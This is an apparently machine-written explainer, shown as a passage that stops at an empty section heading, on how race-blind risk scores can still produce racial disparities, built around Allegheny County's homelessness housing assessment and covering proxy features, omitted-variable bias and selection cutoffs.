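# Why race-blind risk scores can still produce racial disparities: eligibility criteria and proxy features

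## What is a race-blind risk score, and what counts as a racial disparity?

A risk score is a number used to rank people by how likely they are to experience an event, such as a loan default, a hospital admission or a jail booking. Agencies and companies use these scores to decide who receives a scarce service, who pays more or who gets more scrutiny. A score is race-blind if its inputs include neither race nor ethnicity.

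When a risk score leaves out race, racial groups may still receive different scores, and different shares of each group may still receive the service, because the remaining inputs, the predicted event and the rules around the score can all affect groups differently. Homelessness services in the United States are a well-documented example, and the stakes are high because housing is so scarce. ABC News' *Trump's shift from 'Housing First' causing upheaval for homelessness programs* (2026) reports that nearly 750,000 people were homeless in 2025, and that the country has roughly 173,000 long-term supportive beds for chronically homeless people and 235,000 for other groups, including veterans. Few of these beds open up because tenants can stay for years. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh, about 800 units became available in 2019, while more than 2,000 eligible households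 were assessed, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

### From first contact to housing

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) funds much of this housing and requires the localities it funds to run coordinated entry, a process for assessing homeless people and ranking them for scarce housing. Under the federal definition, in eCFR's *§ 578.3 Definitions*, the system must cover the whole area and include a "comprehensive and standardized assessment tool". HUD wanted to replace older practices. According to its *Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2016), many providers were still serving people first come, first served, or choosing the tenants most likely to succeed.

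The two kinds of housing that matter most are permanent supportive housing and rapid rehousing. The Congressional Research Service's *HUD's FY2026 Continuum of Care Program Competition* (2026) describes permanent supportive housing as housing that offers services and has no set length of stay. It is for homeless people with disabilities and for families in which someone has a disability. Rapid rehousing is rental assistance for up to 24 months. It counts as permanent housing because the tenant may stay in the same unit after the assistance ends.

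Suppose a 52-year-old man named Walter has slept in Pittsburgh shelters for fourteen months. He contacts the Allegheny Link, the county's intake office, where staff confirm that he is homeless and then assess him. Since August 2020 they have done this mainly with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), a model that scores people using government records. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that follow.

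The model's inputs, called features, include Walter's age and gender and his history with the county jail, the courts, child welfare, health services and homeless shelters, along with census data on his neighborhood. The county also has race on record, but the model does not use it.

How the model uses the features depends on its target outcome, the recorded event that its developers trained it to predict. The AHA began with three target outcomes: a jail stay, an inpatient stay for behavioral health, and four or more emergency room visits, each within 12 months of the assessment. Hospital care counted only if it was paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. A 2025 update added a further episode of homelessness. The county treats these events as signs of the harm a person may suffer if left unhoused. To train such a model, developers take past clients whose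 outcomes over the following year are known and look for the combination of features that best separates those who had the event from those who did not. The result is a function f that takes a person's features x and estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of the event Y given those features.

In the version Cheng and colleagues studied, each of three models gave a client a number from 1 to 20. The county grouped these numbers, added them and converted the sum into a final score from 1 to 10. Since the last step sorts people into tenths, the final score is a rank, not a probability. A high rank does not mean that the event will happen. By the county's figures, 39 percent of the people in the riskiest tenth had a jail booking within the year.

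Some scores involve no training. With a points table, designers decide in advance how many points each answer earns, and an interviewer adds them up. The VI-SPDAT, the vulnerability survey the county used before the AHA, works this way.

Suppose Walter scores 8. That score alone does not get him a home. Staff next check him against eligibility criteria, the conditions a person must meet to receive a service whatever their score. They look at whether he is chronically homeless, has a disability, is a veteran or is fleeing domestic violence. A coordinator then puts him on the waiting lists for the programs he qualifies for. Staff remove him from the lists if they cannot reach him for 45 days and he is not in a shelter or a street outreach program.

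When a provider has a vacancy, it asks the county for a referral. The county fills the place with the highest-scoring person on the relevant list, although a staff member remains responsible for the decision. The provider then enrolls Walter. Cheng and colleagues count him as "served" at this point. This is a reasonable measure, but it slightly overcounts the people served, because some clients turn the offer down and others are in hospital or jail when it arrives.

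### Chronic homelessness and disability

Chronic homelessness, one of the criteria on that list, has a federal definition in the eCFR that requires a disability as well as a long time spent homeless. The person must have been living on the street or in another place not meant for habitation, in an emergency shelter, or in a safe haven, which is a small residence for people with severe mental illness. They must have lived this way for 12 months without a break, or on at least four occasions in the past three years that add up to 12 months, with at least seven nights elsewhere between occasions. A family qualifies if its head of household meets these criteria.

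The disabling conditions named in the statute behind the regulation include substance use disorder, serious mental illness, developmental disability, post-traumatic stress disorder and cognitive impairment from a brain injury (Federal Register, 2015). Other federal rules use different definitions. The National Alliance to End Homelessness objects in *FY2026 Continuum of Care Competition NOFO Information* (2026) that HUD's latest funding terms use a narrower definition for one exemption, which would leave out people with HIV/AIDS and many whose main diagnosis is a substance use disorder.

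A stay of fewer than 90 days in a jail, hospital or treatment facility does not interrupt a spell of homelessness, and the days count toward the 12 months, but a longer stay does interrupt it. In Allegheny County, a jail record can therefore affect a client's case in two ways, as a feature of the score and as a gap in the client's qualifying time.

A single adult must have a disability to count as chronically homeless, so an analyst cannot treat the two criteria as independent. But not every single adult with a disability is chronically homeless. Among the single adults whom Cheng and colleagues studied, over 90 percent reported a disability, while about 25 to 39 percent were chronically homeless, depending on the group and the period. Because disability was so common among the people assessed, the length of their homelessness must largely determine who counts as chronically homeless.

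The priority that chronically homeless people get for supportive housing now varies more from place to place. HUD's 2016 notice urged localities to fill supportive housing in order of time spent homeless and severity of need, with chronically homeless people first. HUD rescinded that advice in its *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025). Under the *New HUD Guidance* (2026), localities no longer have to reserve all federally funded supportive housing for chronically homeless people, although projects on earlier grants must still follow the terms of those grants. The disability requirement for supportive housing remains.

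### Both criteria are lawful, and disability is protected

Disability, like race, is a protected characteristic, so a lack of legal protection does not explain its use as a criterion. The Fair Housing Act, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act all prohibit discrimination against disabled people, and HUD's 2016 notice reminded localities that their priority lists had to comply with all three. The Fair Housing Act does not list veteran status, but federal employment law and some states' housing laws protect it.

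An agency may run a program for disabled people even though disability is legally protected. Federal regulations limit supportive housing to households in which someone has a disability. But an agency may not favor one disability over another. HUD said in 2016 that a locality may rank people by their level of need for the assistance, but that ranking them by specific disabilities would conflict with fair housing requirements. NC Balance of State Continuum of Care's *Coordinated Assessment Exchange* (2017), a briefing for homelessness agencies in North Carolina, passed on the same rule from HUD's 2017 notice on coordinated entry, listing "a specific diagnosis or disability" among the things that may not decide priority. Walter's mental illness can therefore make him eligible for supportive housing, and the severity of his needs can move him up the list, but he cannot be given priority because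 he has a particular diagnosis.

Veterans have their own programs. In July 2025, HUD announced about $34 million for about 3,400 new vouchers that combine rental help with veterans' services (HUD, 2025). Allegheny County also reserves some of its beds for veterans.

Disability and veteran status are not racial categories, and agencies may lawfully use both to allocate housing. If one racial group has a larger share of veterans or of people with a documented disability, a rule that uses these criteria will still affect the groups differently, even if it never mentions race. Lawyers call this kind of unequal burden disparate impact, and it is not necessarily unlawful.

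### What race-blindness promises

A race-blind score guarantees only that two people with identical features receive identical scores, whatever their race. If a clerk changed only the race entry in Walter's file, his score would still be 8.

A score is race-blind only in how it is calculated. Black and white clients may still have different features, the county's records may be less complete for one group, and the score may predict less accurately for one group. Leaving race out of the calculation also doesn't control what happens afterward, when staff check eligibility, try to reach clients and make referrals. Allegheny County keeps race out of the model but has it on file, which is how outside researchers were able to compare the groups.

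### Three different gaps

When people say a scoring system produces a racial disparity, they may mean any of three things. A score gap is a difference between racial groups in the distribution of scores. A service gap is a difference in the share of each group that receives the service. The third is a gap among people of equal need, whose chances of receiving the service differ by racial group.

Let R be a person's racial group, S their score, and N their need, and let D = 1 if they receive the service. A score gap means the distribution of S differs by R. A service gap means P(D = 1 | R) differs by R. A gap at equal need means P(D = 1 | N = n, R) differs by R for at least one level of need n.

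These can conflict within a single system. In the invented example below, need is either high or low, and the score measures it perfectly, so everyone with high need scores 8 and everyone with low need scores 3.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 100 | 100 |
| High need (score 8) | 40 | 60 |
| Low need (score 3) | 60 | 40 |
| Average score | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| High-need people housed | 20 of 40 (50%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
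| Low-need people housed | 6 of 60 (10%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| All people housed | 26 of 100 (26%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

At each level of need, people in group B are less likely to be housed than people in group A. Comparing only scores would show group B ahead by one point, and comparing only overall housing rates would show no difference, at 26 percent for each group. The overall rates match only because group B has more high-need members, which offsets their lower chances at each level. If the system housed group B at group A's rates for each level of need, 34 of its members would get a place instead of 26.

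The score in this example is sound, but group B might still do worse because some of the beds are reserved for people who meet an eligibility criterion, and a larger share of group A meets it.

Averages can also mislead because housing is so scarce that the top of the score distribution matters far more than the middle. If half of one group scores 1 and half scores 9, while everyone in another group scores 5, both groups average 5. But if only people who score 9 are housed, no one in the second group gets housing.

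The gap at equal need is probably what most people have in mind when they call a system unfair. It is also the hardest to measure, because the table assumes a true record of each person's need. No agency has one, so researchers have to use a substitute. HUD's 2016 notice defined severe need partly by heavy use of emergency rooms, jails and psychiatric facilities. These are close to the events that the AHA predicts, but someone can be in great need and appear in none of those records.

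The choice of substitute can change whether a disparity appears. Cheng and colleagues examined housing decisions from before the AHA came into use and found no racial gap among people with equal VI-SPDAT scores. But among people with equal AHA scores, calculated afterwards for the same period, white clients at the top of the scale were more likely to be served than Black clients.

Researchers must also choose what else to hold constant. Cheng and colleagues also adjust some of their models for chronic homelessness, disability and veteran status. This tests whether people who are alike on those criteria fare alike, which is a narrower question than whether people in equal need do. If the criteria favor one group, the adjustment removes that part of the gap from the estimate.

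## How can a score that never sees race differ by race?

A race-blind score can differ by race because the features it uses differ by race. This is easiest to see in a points table, where the score is the sum of the points for each feature.

Let S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ, where each x is a feature and each w is its weight, the number of points that one unit of the feature adds. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the gap between groups A and B is:

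average S in A − average S in B = the sum, over all features j, of wⱼ × (average xⱼ in A − average xⱼ in B)

The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, a 1973 method that economists often apply to wage gaps, splits the difference between two groups' averages into two parts. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) attributes one part to differences in the groups' features and the other to the same feature counting for more in one group than in the other. A race-blind score gives everyone the same weights, so only the difference in features remains.

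A feature therefore contributes to the gap only if it has some weight and its average differs between the groups. This invented points table for homeless clients shows each possibility:

| Feature | Points | Share of group A | Share of group B | Contribution to the gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail stay in the past year | 4 | 30% | 20% | +0.4 |
| Frequent emergency room visits | 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
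| Reports past trauma | 2 | 40% | 60% | −0.4 |
| Veteran | 0 | 15% | 5% | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0 |

Veteran status is three times as common in group A but earns no points, so it doesn't affect the score. Emergency room visits earn points but are equally common in both groups, so they don't create a gap. The other two features create gaps in opposite directions that cancel out, and both groups average 2.75 points. If the designers dropped the trauma question, the averages would differ by 0.4 points.

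Contributions that cancel on average don't cancel for each person. The trauma question raises group B's average, but it doesn't raise the score of a client in group B who has no history of trauma. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* makes the same point with simulated loan applicants. SHAP is a software tool that splits a model's output for each person among the features, so that the parts add up to that output. This extends the calculation above to models that are not simple sums. In one simulation, the data understated women's job histories and their loan defaults. The first error made women look riskier and the second made them look safer, and the average scores of men and women did not measurably differ. Splitting the scores by feature revealed both errors.

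When a model does not simply add up its features, two groups can have the same average on every feature and still have different average scores. Suppose that 40 percent of each group has had a jail stay, 40 percent of each group visits the emergency room frequently, and a score gives 5 points only to people with both features. If the same 40 percent of group A have both, its average score is 2 points. If only 10 percent of group B have both, its average is 0.5, a gap that comparing the groups one feature at a time would not reveal.

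### What deleting race does to the other weights

Designers choose the weights in a points table, but a trained model learns its weights from data. Those weights change when the developers remove race as an input.

Suppose an outcome Y depends on one feature X and on race R, coded 0 or 1, so that Y = a + bX + cR plus random noise. A developer who leaves out R and fits a straight line by least squares, the standard method, gets a slope of Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Var(X) is the variance of X, a measure of how widely it varies, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. Substituting the formula for Y gives:

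new weight on X = b + c × Cov(X, R)/Var(X)

Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias, and collecting more data does not shrink it. It is zero only if race makes no difference to the outcome once X is known (c = 0) or if X is uncorrelated with race.

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives an example of ten fictitious workers. Their monthly salary is 1,000, plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. The five immigrants have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 years of education, and the five natives have 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10. A data scientist who wants to ignore ethnicity fits salary to education alone. The covariance between education and being an immigrant is −0.65 and the variance of education is 11.61, so the weight on education rises by −500 × (−0.65/11.61), or about 28. The fitted rule predicts a salary of 602 plus 128 per year of education.

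This rule underpays people with little schooling and overpays people with a lot, compared with the true reward for education. In the example, immigrants average 4 years of education and natives 6.6, so more of the underpayment falls on immigrants.

Žliobaitė concludes that removing the sensitive variable is "likely to amplify discrimination", but whether it does depends on the comparison. The actual salary gap between the two groups is 760, and a model that used ethnicity would reproduce all of it. The blind model predicts a gap of 128 × 2.6, or about 333. Žliobaitė recommends fitting the model with ethnicity included and then replacing the ethnicity term with a constant. Education would then keep its weight of 100, and the gap would be 260. Blindness thus removes most of the 500 penalty, but education's higher weight in the blind model restores 73 of it.

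In a linear model with one feature, the amount that comes back is c multiplied by the squared correlation between that feature and race. In the salary example, the squared correlation is about 0.146, so the amount is 0.146 × 500 = 73. With several features, the multiplier is the share of the variation in race that the features jointly account for in a linear regression. Deleting race removes all of c from the gap if the features account for none of that variation, and nothing if they account for all of it.

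*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) calls the part of a linear model's group gap that comes from the sensitive attribute itself "direct" and the part that comes from correlated features "indirect". In the salary example, deleting ethnicity reduces the direct part from 500 to zero and raises the indirect part from 260 to 333.

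The same thing can happen when the missing variable is something other than race. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers a model that scores applicants. If women do more public service than men, and public service matters to the outcome but is missing from the data, features that differ by gender will partly stand in for it. The scores can then respond to signs of gender even if every outcome in the training data is accurate, although biased outcome records are a common source of this problem.

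### Redundant encoding

How much of race's effect remains in a race-blind score depends on how well the score's features predict race. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes discrimination based on redundant encoding, in which a decision-maker replaces an explicit test for group membership with one that is "in practice, essentially equivalent". The paper presents this as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", the idea that one can prevent discrimination by ignoring race or sex.

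Dwork and colleagues give the example of a Facebook profile. Deleting the fields for a user's sex and for the sex they are interested in almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, because his friendships remain. An informal study they cite found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends were enough to predict his own. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to certain neighborhoods because of who lives there, is an older example that uses addresses instead of friendships. A lender who redlines usually knows what the address stands for. But Dwork and colleagues warn that the user, the advertising network and the advertisers may all be unaware that a user's data encode such a trait, and the encoding can still have a discriminatory effect.

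Many weak clues can together indicate a person's race, even without a strong one such as an address. For example, imagine two groups of equal size and a set of yes-or-no features, each present in 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, and independent of one another within each group. Guessing a person's group from one feature would be right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote of 25 features, which assigns a person to group A if they have at least 13 of them, would be right about 85 percent of the time. With 101 features, a majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time.

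The vote improves because the difference between the groups grows faster than the random variation. With n features, members of group A have 0.6n of them on average and members of group B have 0.4n, a difference of 0.2n. The standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically are from their group's average, is √(0.24n), so it doubles only when n quadruples. The two averages are about two standard deviations apart at 25 features and about four apart at 101.

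*Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, notes that visiting Pinterest was slightly correlated with being female. One such visit isn't enough to identify anyone's gender, but a full browsing history contains many similar clues. If developers delete a protected attribute that a model was using, the chapter explains, retraining will produce an essentially equivalent model from other features that encode the same information. This can happen without the developers intending it, because training optimizes for accuracy, and if race helped to predict the outcome, so will any combination of features that reconstructs race.

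This argument is strongest for large sets of features and weakens when the features overlap. The 98 percent figure assumes that each feature adds independent information, but a jail booking, a court case and a night in jail may all record the same arrest. If every pair of the 101 features had a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the majority vote would be right only about 73 percent of the time, and adding more features like these would barely help. *Classification* also notes that a small set of features, chosen by hand to be roughly independent, may contain no good encoding of the protected attribute. A survey with a dozen questions and a model with a hundred administrative variables therefore need separate checks.

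Overlap between features can also make race easier to recover. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) gives an example with students' scores in two courses. The second score depends only on something unrelated to group membership, such as skill. The first is the same number plus a bonus for members of one group. The first score alone reveals little about a student's group, because skill varies so much, and the second alone reveals nothing. Subtracting the second from the first reveals the group exactly. An analyst who removed only the features most correlated with race would leave the second score in place. One who looked at each feature separately would underestimate how much the two scores together reveal about group membership.

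*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) traces the finding that leaving out protected attributes is generally not enough to papers from 2008 and 2010. How much leaving them out achieves in a given dataset has to be measured, as a later section discusses.

### How a cutoff magnifies a small gap

Small differences in features can also add up in the score itself. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, give a formula for this from research on hiring tests. Let d be the gap between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If an employer adds up k tests with equal weight, the gap in the total is:

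d of the total = (sum of the separate d's) / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the tests. Ten uncorrelated tests, each with a gap of 0.1 in the same direction, produce a total with a gap of about 0.32. If r is 0.3, the gap is only about 0.16. Correlated tests add less to the gap because they partly measure the same thing.

Sackett and colleagues show that the gap in a total is usually larger than the average of the separate gaps. For example, combining a test that has a gap of 1.0 with an uncorrelated test that has no gap gives a gap of 0.71, rather than the average of 0.5. An agency that adds a question with no gap to a survey that has one should therefore expect the gap to shrink less than averaging suggests.

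The effect of a score gap then depends on how many people the program can take. Žliobaitė imagines an employer whose algorithm ranks every applicant of one nationality above every applicant of another. If the employer interviews everyone, both groups are interviewed at the same rate despite the largest possible gap in ranking. When there are few places, even a small gap has visible effects.

Suppose that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with equal spread, and that group A's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher than group B's. If the agency serves everyone above a cutoff that 10 percent of group B exceed, that cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above group B's average but only 1.08 above group A's, so about 14 percent of group A exceed it. Members of group A are therefore about 40 percent more likely to be served, even though the two curves overlap almost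 entirely.

The table, from figures in Sackett and colleagues, gives the share of the lower-scoring group that passes for several gaps and cutoffs:

| Share of higher-scoring group that passes | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.1% | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| 25% | 19.2% | 12.1% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

At a gap of 0.2, the lower-scoring group's chance of passing falls from 84 percent of the other group's to 66 percent as the cutoff rises. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) proves that, for normal distributions with fixed averages, the ratio of the higher-scoring group's selection rate to the lower-scoring group's grows without limit, and roughly exponentially, as the cutoff moves further into the tail. This happens because the bell curve drops by a larger proportion with each step outward, so the same small gap in averages makes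 a larger relative difference at a higher cutoff.

As fewer people pass, the difference in percentage points shrinks, while the disparity measured by the ratio grows. At a gap of 0.2, the difference is 7.9 points when half of the higher-scoring group passes and 1.7 points when 5 percent does. Both measures are correct, but readers need both because scarcity looks worse for the lower-scoring group if a report gives only the ratio, and better if it gives only the difference.

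Housing in Allegheny County is scarce, but the overall cutoff is not in the extreme tail of the scores. The units that opened in 2019 would have covered at most 40 percent of the households assessed. If 40 percent of one group passed, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would let about 48 percent of the other pass. Particular programs may have stricter cutoffs. Real scores also may not follow a bell curve. When a score has only a few possible values, many people tie, and moving the cutoff by one point can change the pass rates abruptly.

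In small programs, selection rates can also differ by chance. Sackett and colleagues consider an employer that picks 30 people from 300 applicants, of whom 60 belong to a minority. Even if scores have the same distribution in both groups, the minority's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the majority's in 24 percent of such rounds. With a true gap of 0.2 standard deviations, that share rises to 53 percent. The selection rates from a single round are therefore weak evidence of whether the underlying scores differ between the groups.

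### A model that could reconstruct race and a model that does

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes capacity, where a model's features contain enough information to predict race, from proxy use, where the model's predictions depend on that information. Researchers disagree about what else makes a feature a proxy (covered in a later section), but most definitions draw on one or both of these ideas.

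*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a bank that knows its applicants' zip codes. Two of the zip codes are mostly white and two are mostly Black, so the bank could infer race from them. If it lends only in the two mostly white zip codes, it uses that inference. If it has the same data but lends in one mostly white and one mostly Black zip code, perhaps because both are suburbs, it uses zip codes but not the racial information in them.

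In another version of the example, the bank hides what it is doing. It uses zip codes to pick out white applicants, then adds offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably turn it down. Offers no longer correlate with race, but the rule still depends on a calculation that identifies race. An auditor who compared only approval rates would miss this, so Datta and colleagues examine a model's internal steps for one that both closely predicts race and changes the final decision.

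They don't treat the capacity to reconstruct race as a fault in itself, for a practical reason. A model with enough features can be expected to predict any protected characteristic, so a rule against models that could reconstruct race would forbid most machine learning.

When race is on file, the omitted-variable formula gives another way to check whether a model uses a feature as a proxy for race. An analyst can fit the model with and without race and compare the weights. If a feature's weight barely changes, the race-blind model was not relying on that feature to stand in for race. SHAP's loan simulations show the opposite case, with sex instead of race. The data understated women's defaults, but the model's scores at first showed no gap between men and women because none of its four features was correlated with sex. A gap appeared when the developers added a record of purchases from a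 certain brand, which was correlated with sex. When they then added sex itself, the part of the gap attributed to the purchases shifted to sex, which showed that the purchases had been standing in for it.

Real data are harder to interpret because the analyst does not know which variables are missing. Adding race to the model may change a feature's weight because race is itself a proxy for something unrecorded, such as family wealth or the quality of local clinics. The change shows that the feature carried information associated with race, but not why race was associated with the outcome.

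Scores can differ by race even when no feature is used as a proxy for race. If race adds nothing to the prediction once the features are known, c is zero and deleting race changes no weights. The groups will still have different average scores if, for example, one has more recorded jail stays and jail stays add points. This gap comes entirely from the features, and deciding whether it is justified requires asking what those records measure and whether they measure it equally well for both groups.

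## What happened when Allegheny County adopted a race-blind housing score?

In August 2020, Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT, a survey that did not use race but on average gave white clients higher scores. Its successor, the AHA, also did not use race, and it gave Black and white clients similar scores. White clients were more likely than Black clients to get a place in a housing program both before and after the change. Cheng and colleagues found that most of the remaining gap arose among clients who took a different assessment, usually because the county had too little data on them to use the AHA.

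### How the AHA turned records into a score

*Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020), by the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, describes how the first version worked. The centre assembled up to 1,106 features for each of 5,531 assessments from 2016 and early 2017. Most of the features were about other members of the client's household. The centre then trained a separate model for each of the three harms: a jail booking, a psychiatric inpatient stay and frequent emergency room visits.

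The centre used LASSO regression, a method that gives each feature a weight and sets the weights of the less useful features to zero. This left 77 features in the inpatient model, 34 in the jail model and 25 in the emergency room model.

Each model sorts clients by predicted risk into 20 groups of equal size, and the county converts the group number into points:

| Group (20 is the highest risk) | Share of clients | Points |
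|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 5 |
| 18–19 | 10% | 4 |
| 15–17 | 15% | 3 |
| 10–14 | 25% | 2 |
| 5–9 | 25% | 1 |
| 1–4 | 20% | 0 |

The final score depends on the total points from the three models. If Walter is in group 16 for jail, group 18 for emergency rooms and group 11 for inpatient care, he gets 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 points out of a possible 15. A man in group 20 for jail and group 1 for both kinds of hospital care gets 5. The AHA therefore tends to score people at risk of several harms higher than people at very high risk of one.

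The centre tested the score on clients it had held back from training. If one client later had a psychiatric inpatient stay and another did not, the AHA ranked the first above the second 83 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the VI-SPDAT. This measure is called the AUC, and random ranking would score 50 percent.

The centre's list of features for the AHA does not include disability, veteran status or chronic homelessness. These criteria can affect the score only through other records, such as a psychiatric diagnosis or a long shelter stay. After scoring, the county uses them to decide eligibility and break ties, according to *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020), the county Department of Human Services' reply to an outside audit. Ties are common because there are only ten possible scores. When two people have the same score, a chronically homeless person goes ahead of one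 who is not, and a veteran goes ahead of a non-veteran.

### When a client gets a second score

The AHA works poorly for people with few local records. A man who has just arrived from Ohio may have spent years in hospitals and jails there, but Allegheny County's data would show none of it. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness*, the auditors Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues (2020) warned that the model fills in missing health records with zeros, which could hide a disability and make a client's risk look lower than it is.

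The county has a survey, Alt-AHA, for such clients. Staff must use it if the client has had an ID in the county's data system for less than 90 days, arrived in the county within the last 90 days, has not lived there consistently, or is fleeing domestic violence and may have been unable to use services. Staff sometimes use it in other cases, and they must record the reason.

Alt-AHA uses a subset of the VI-SPDAT's questions. The centre trained it on past clients' answers to predict the same three harms, again without using race. Unlike the AHA, its 2020 version included answers about military service and disability, so two of the eligibility criteria could affect the score directly.

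The county also calculates an AHA score for these clients and uses the higher of the two scores. This rule protects people whose records are missing, but it also gives them two chances at a high score. Suppose that both scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10 and are independent. A person with one score has a 20 percent chance of getting a 9 or 10. With two scores, that chance rises to 36 percent, because the probability that both are 8 or lower is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The average score rises from 5.5 to 7.15.

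The even spread is a simplification, but Cheng and colleagues found that the two scores were close to independent, with a correlation of −0.02 among clients who had both.

The centre had expected the county to need Alt-AHA in fewer than 10 percent of cases. In the period that Cheng and colleagues studied, staff used it for 18 percent of single adults (24.5 percent of white clients and 11.8 percent of Black clients). Under the assumptions above, this difference alone would lead to 23.9 percent of white clients and 21.9 percent of Black clients scoring 9 or 10, even if the two groups were equally at risk.

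White clients took Alt-AHA more often largely because the county had less data on them. When staff set aside a white client's AHA score, it was usually because the client had not lived in the county consistently, had poor data or had used few services. Black clients were more likely to have a long local record. Among clients who took Alt-AHA, it was also more likely to help those who were white, replacing the AHA score for about 84 percent of white clients and about two-thirds of Black clients.

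Whether the second chance is unfair depends partly on whether a 10 means the same thing on both scales. Cheng and colleagues write that the developers calibrated Alt-AHA so that it would. The centre's own 2020 figures suggest otherwise, at least for the first version:

| Had the event within a year | Top tenth on the AHA | Top tenth on Alt-AHA |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric inpatient stay | 63% | 47% |
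| Frequent emergency room visits | 67% | 51% |
| Jail booking | 42% | 33% |

A client who reached 10 through Alt-AHA therefore had a lower risk, on average, than one who reached it through the AHA. But the county could not have just used the AHA for these clients, because a score that counts unknown hospital stays as no stays may be less accurate.

### What the audit and the forecast showed

Before the launch, the county had evidence that the AHA would treat the races alike. Castillo and colleagues, who audited the tool for the consulting firm Eticas, found that among 3,829 single clients, the AHA gave a score of 9 or 10 to 22.9 percent of white clients and 23.0 percent of Black clients.

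Almost the same share of Black and white clients received high scores because the score adds three risks, and the racial differences in those risks offset each other, as they did for jail stays and trauma in the points table. In the year after assessment, white clients were more likely than Black clients to have a psychiatric inpatient stay (22.6 versus 20.4 percent) and to visit emergency rooms frequently (25.9 versus 22.9 percent), while Black clients were more likely to go to jail (21.7 versus 18.7 percent).

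The auditors also compared how often the score missed people who went on to have an event. Of those who later had an inpatient stay, 43 percent of Black clients and 49 percent of white clients had scored below 9. The auditors counted a difference as strong only if one group's miss rate was at least double another's, a lenient test. They tested the tool on the data the centre had used to build the models, so it probably looked more accurate than it would be for new clients. They examined only scores, because the county had not yet used the AHA to house anyone.

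The centre also tried to forecast the housing decisions. Using assessments from November 2018 to December 2019, it simulated how the county would fill 415 places for single people, first with the AHA and then with the VI-SPDAT. Only 176 people would get a place under both tools. Black clients would get 203 of the places under the AHA, up from 127 under the VI-SPDAT. Chronically homeless people would get 56 fewer places under the AHA.

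Black families, however, were forecast to get fewer of the 192 family places under the AHA (85) than under the VI-SPDAT (99). The AHA's forecast effect on Black clients therefore depends on the type of household.

### The gap in service remained

Cheng and colleagues examined 6,542 assessments of Black and white single adults from January 2018 to March 2022, about two-thirds of them done before the change. They excluded families and young people, whose priority also depends on other criteria.

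Staff did follow the new score. Before the change, the AHA scores that the researchers calculated in retrospect were unrelated to whether clients enrolled with a housing provider, once the analysis adjusted for eligibility and demographics. Afterward, each extra point multiplied a client's odds of enrolling by about 1.35. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.)

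Yet the racial gap remained:

| | White clients | Black clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average AHA score, before | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Average AHA score, after | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Enrolled with a provider, before | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| Enrolled with a provider, after | 23.3% | 19.5% |

The gap between white and Black clients' enrollment rates grew from 3.1 to 3.8 percentage points, while the Black rate rose from 82 to 84 percent of the white rate. Neither measure shows a clear change. If Black clients had enrolled at the white rate after the county adopted the race-blind score, about 43 more of them would have had a place.

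The centre's forecast was close for the AHA but far off for the VI-SPDAT, which the AHA replaced. The centre had forecast that Black clients would make up 49 percent of those enrolled under the AHA and 31 percent under the VI-SPDAT. Based on the rates and sample sizes in the study, the actual shares were about 47 percent after the change and 46 percent before it. The forecast and actual figures cover different months and slightly different groups, but that is unlikely to explain the 15-point difference for the VI-SPDAT. A more likely reason is that the centre applied the county's new priority rules to both tools, although the county had not used those rules with the VI-SPDAT. The forecast gain of 76 places therefore compared the AHA with a system the county had never used.

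Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the earlier gap among clients with AHA scores of 9 or 10 had narrowed. In the raw figures, the gap seems to disappear after the change. The regression estimate also suggests that it narrowed, but the margin of error is wide enough to include both a large improvement and none. The finding is best read as inconclusive, rather than as proof that the gap stayed the same.

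### Where the remaining gap arose

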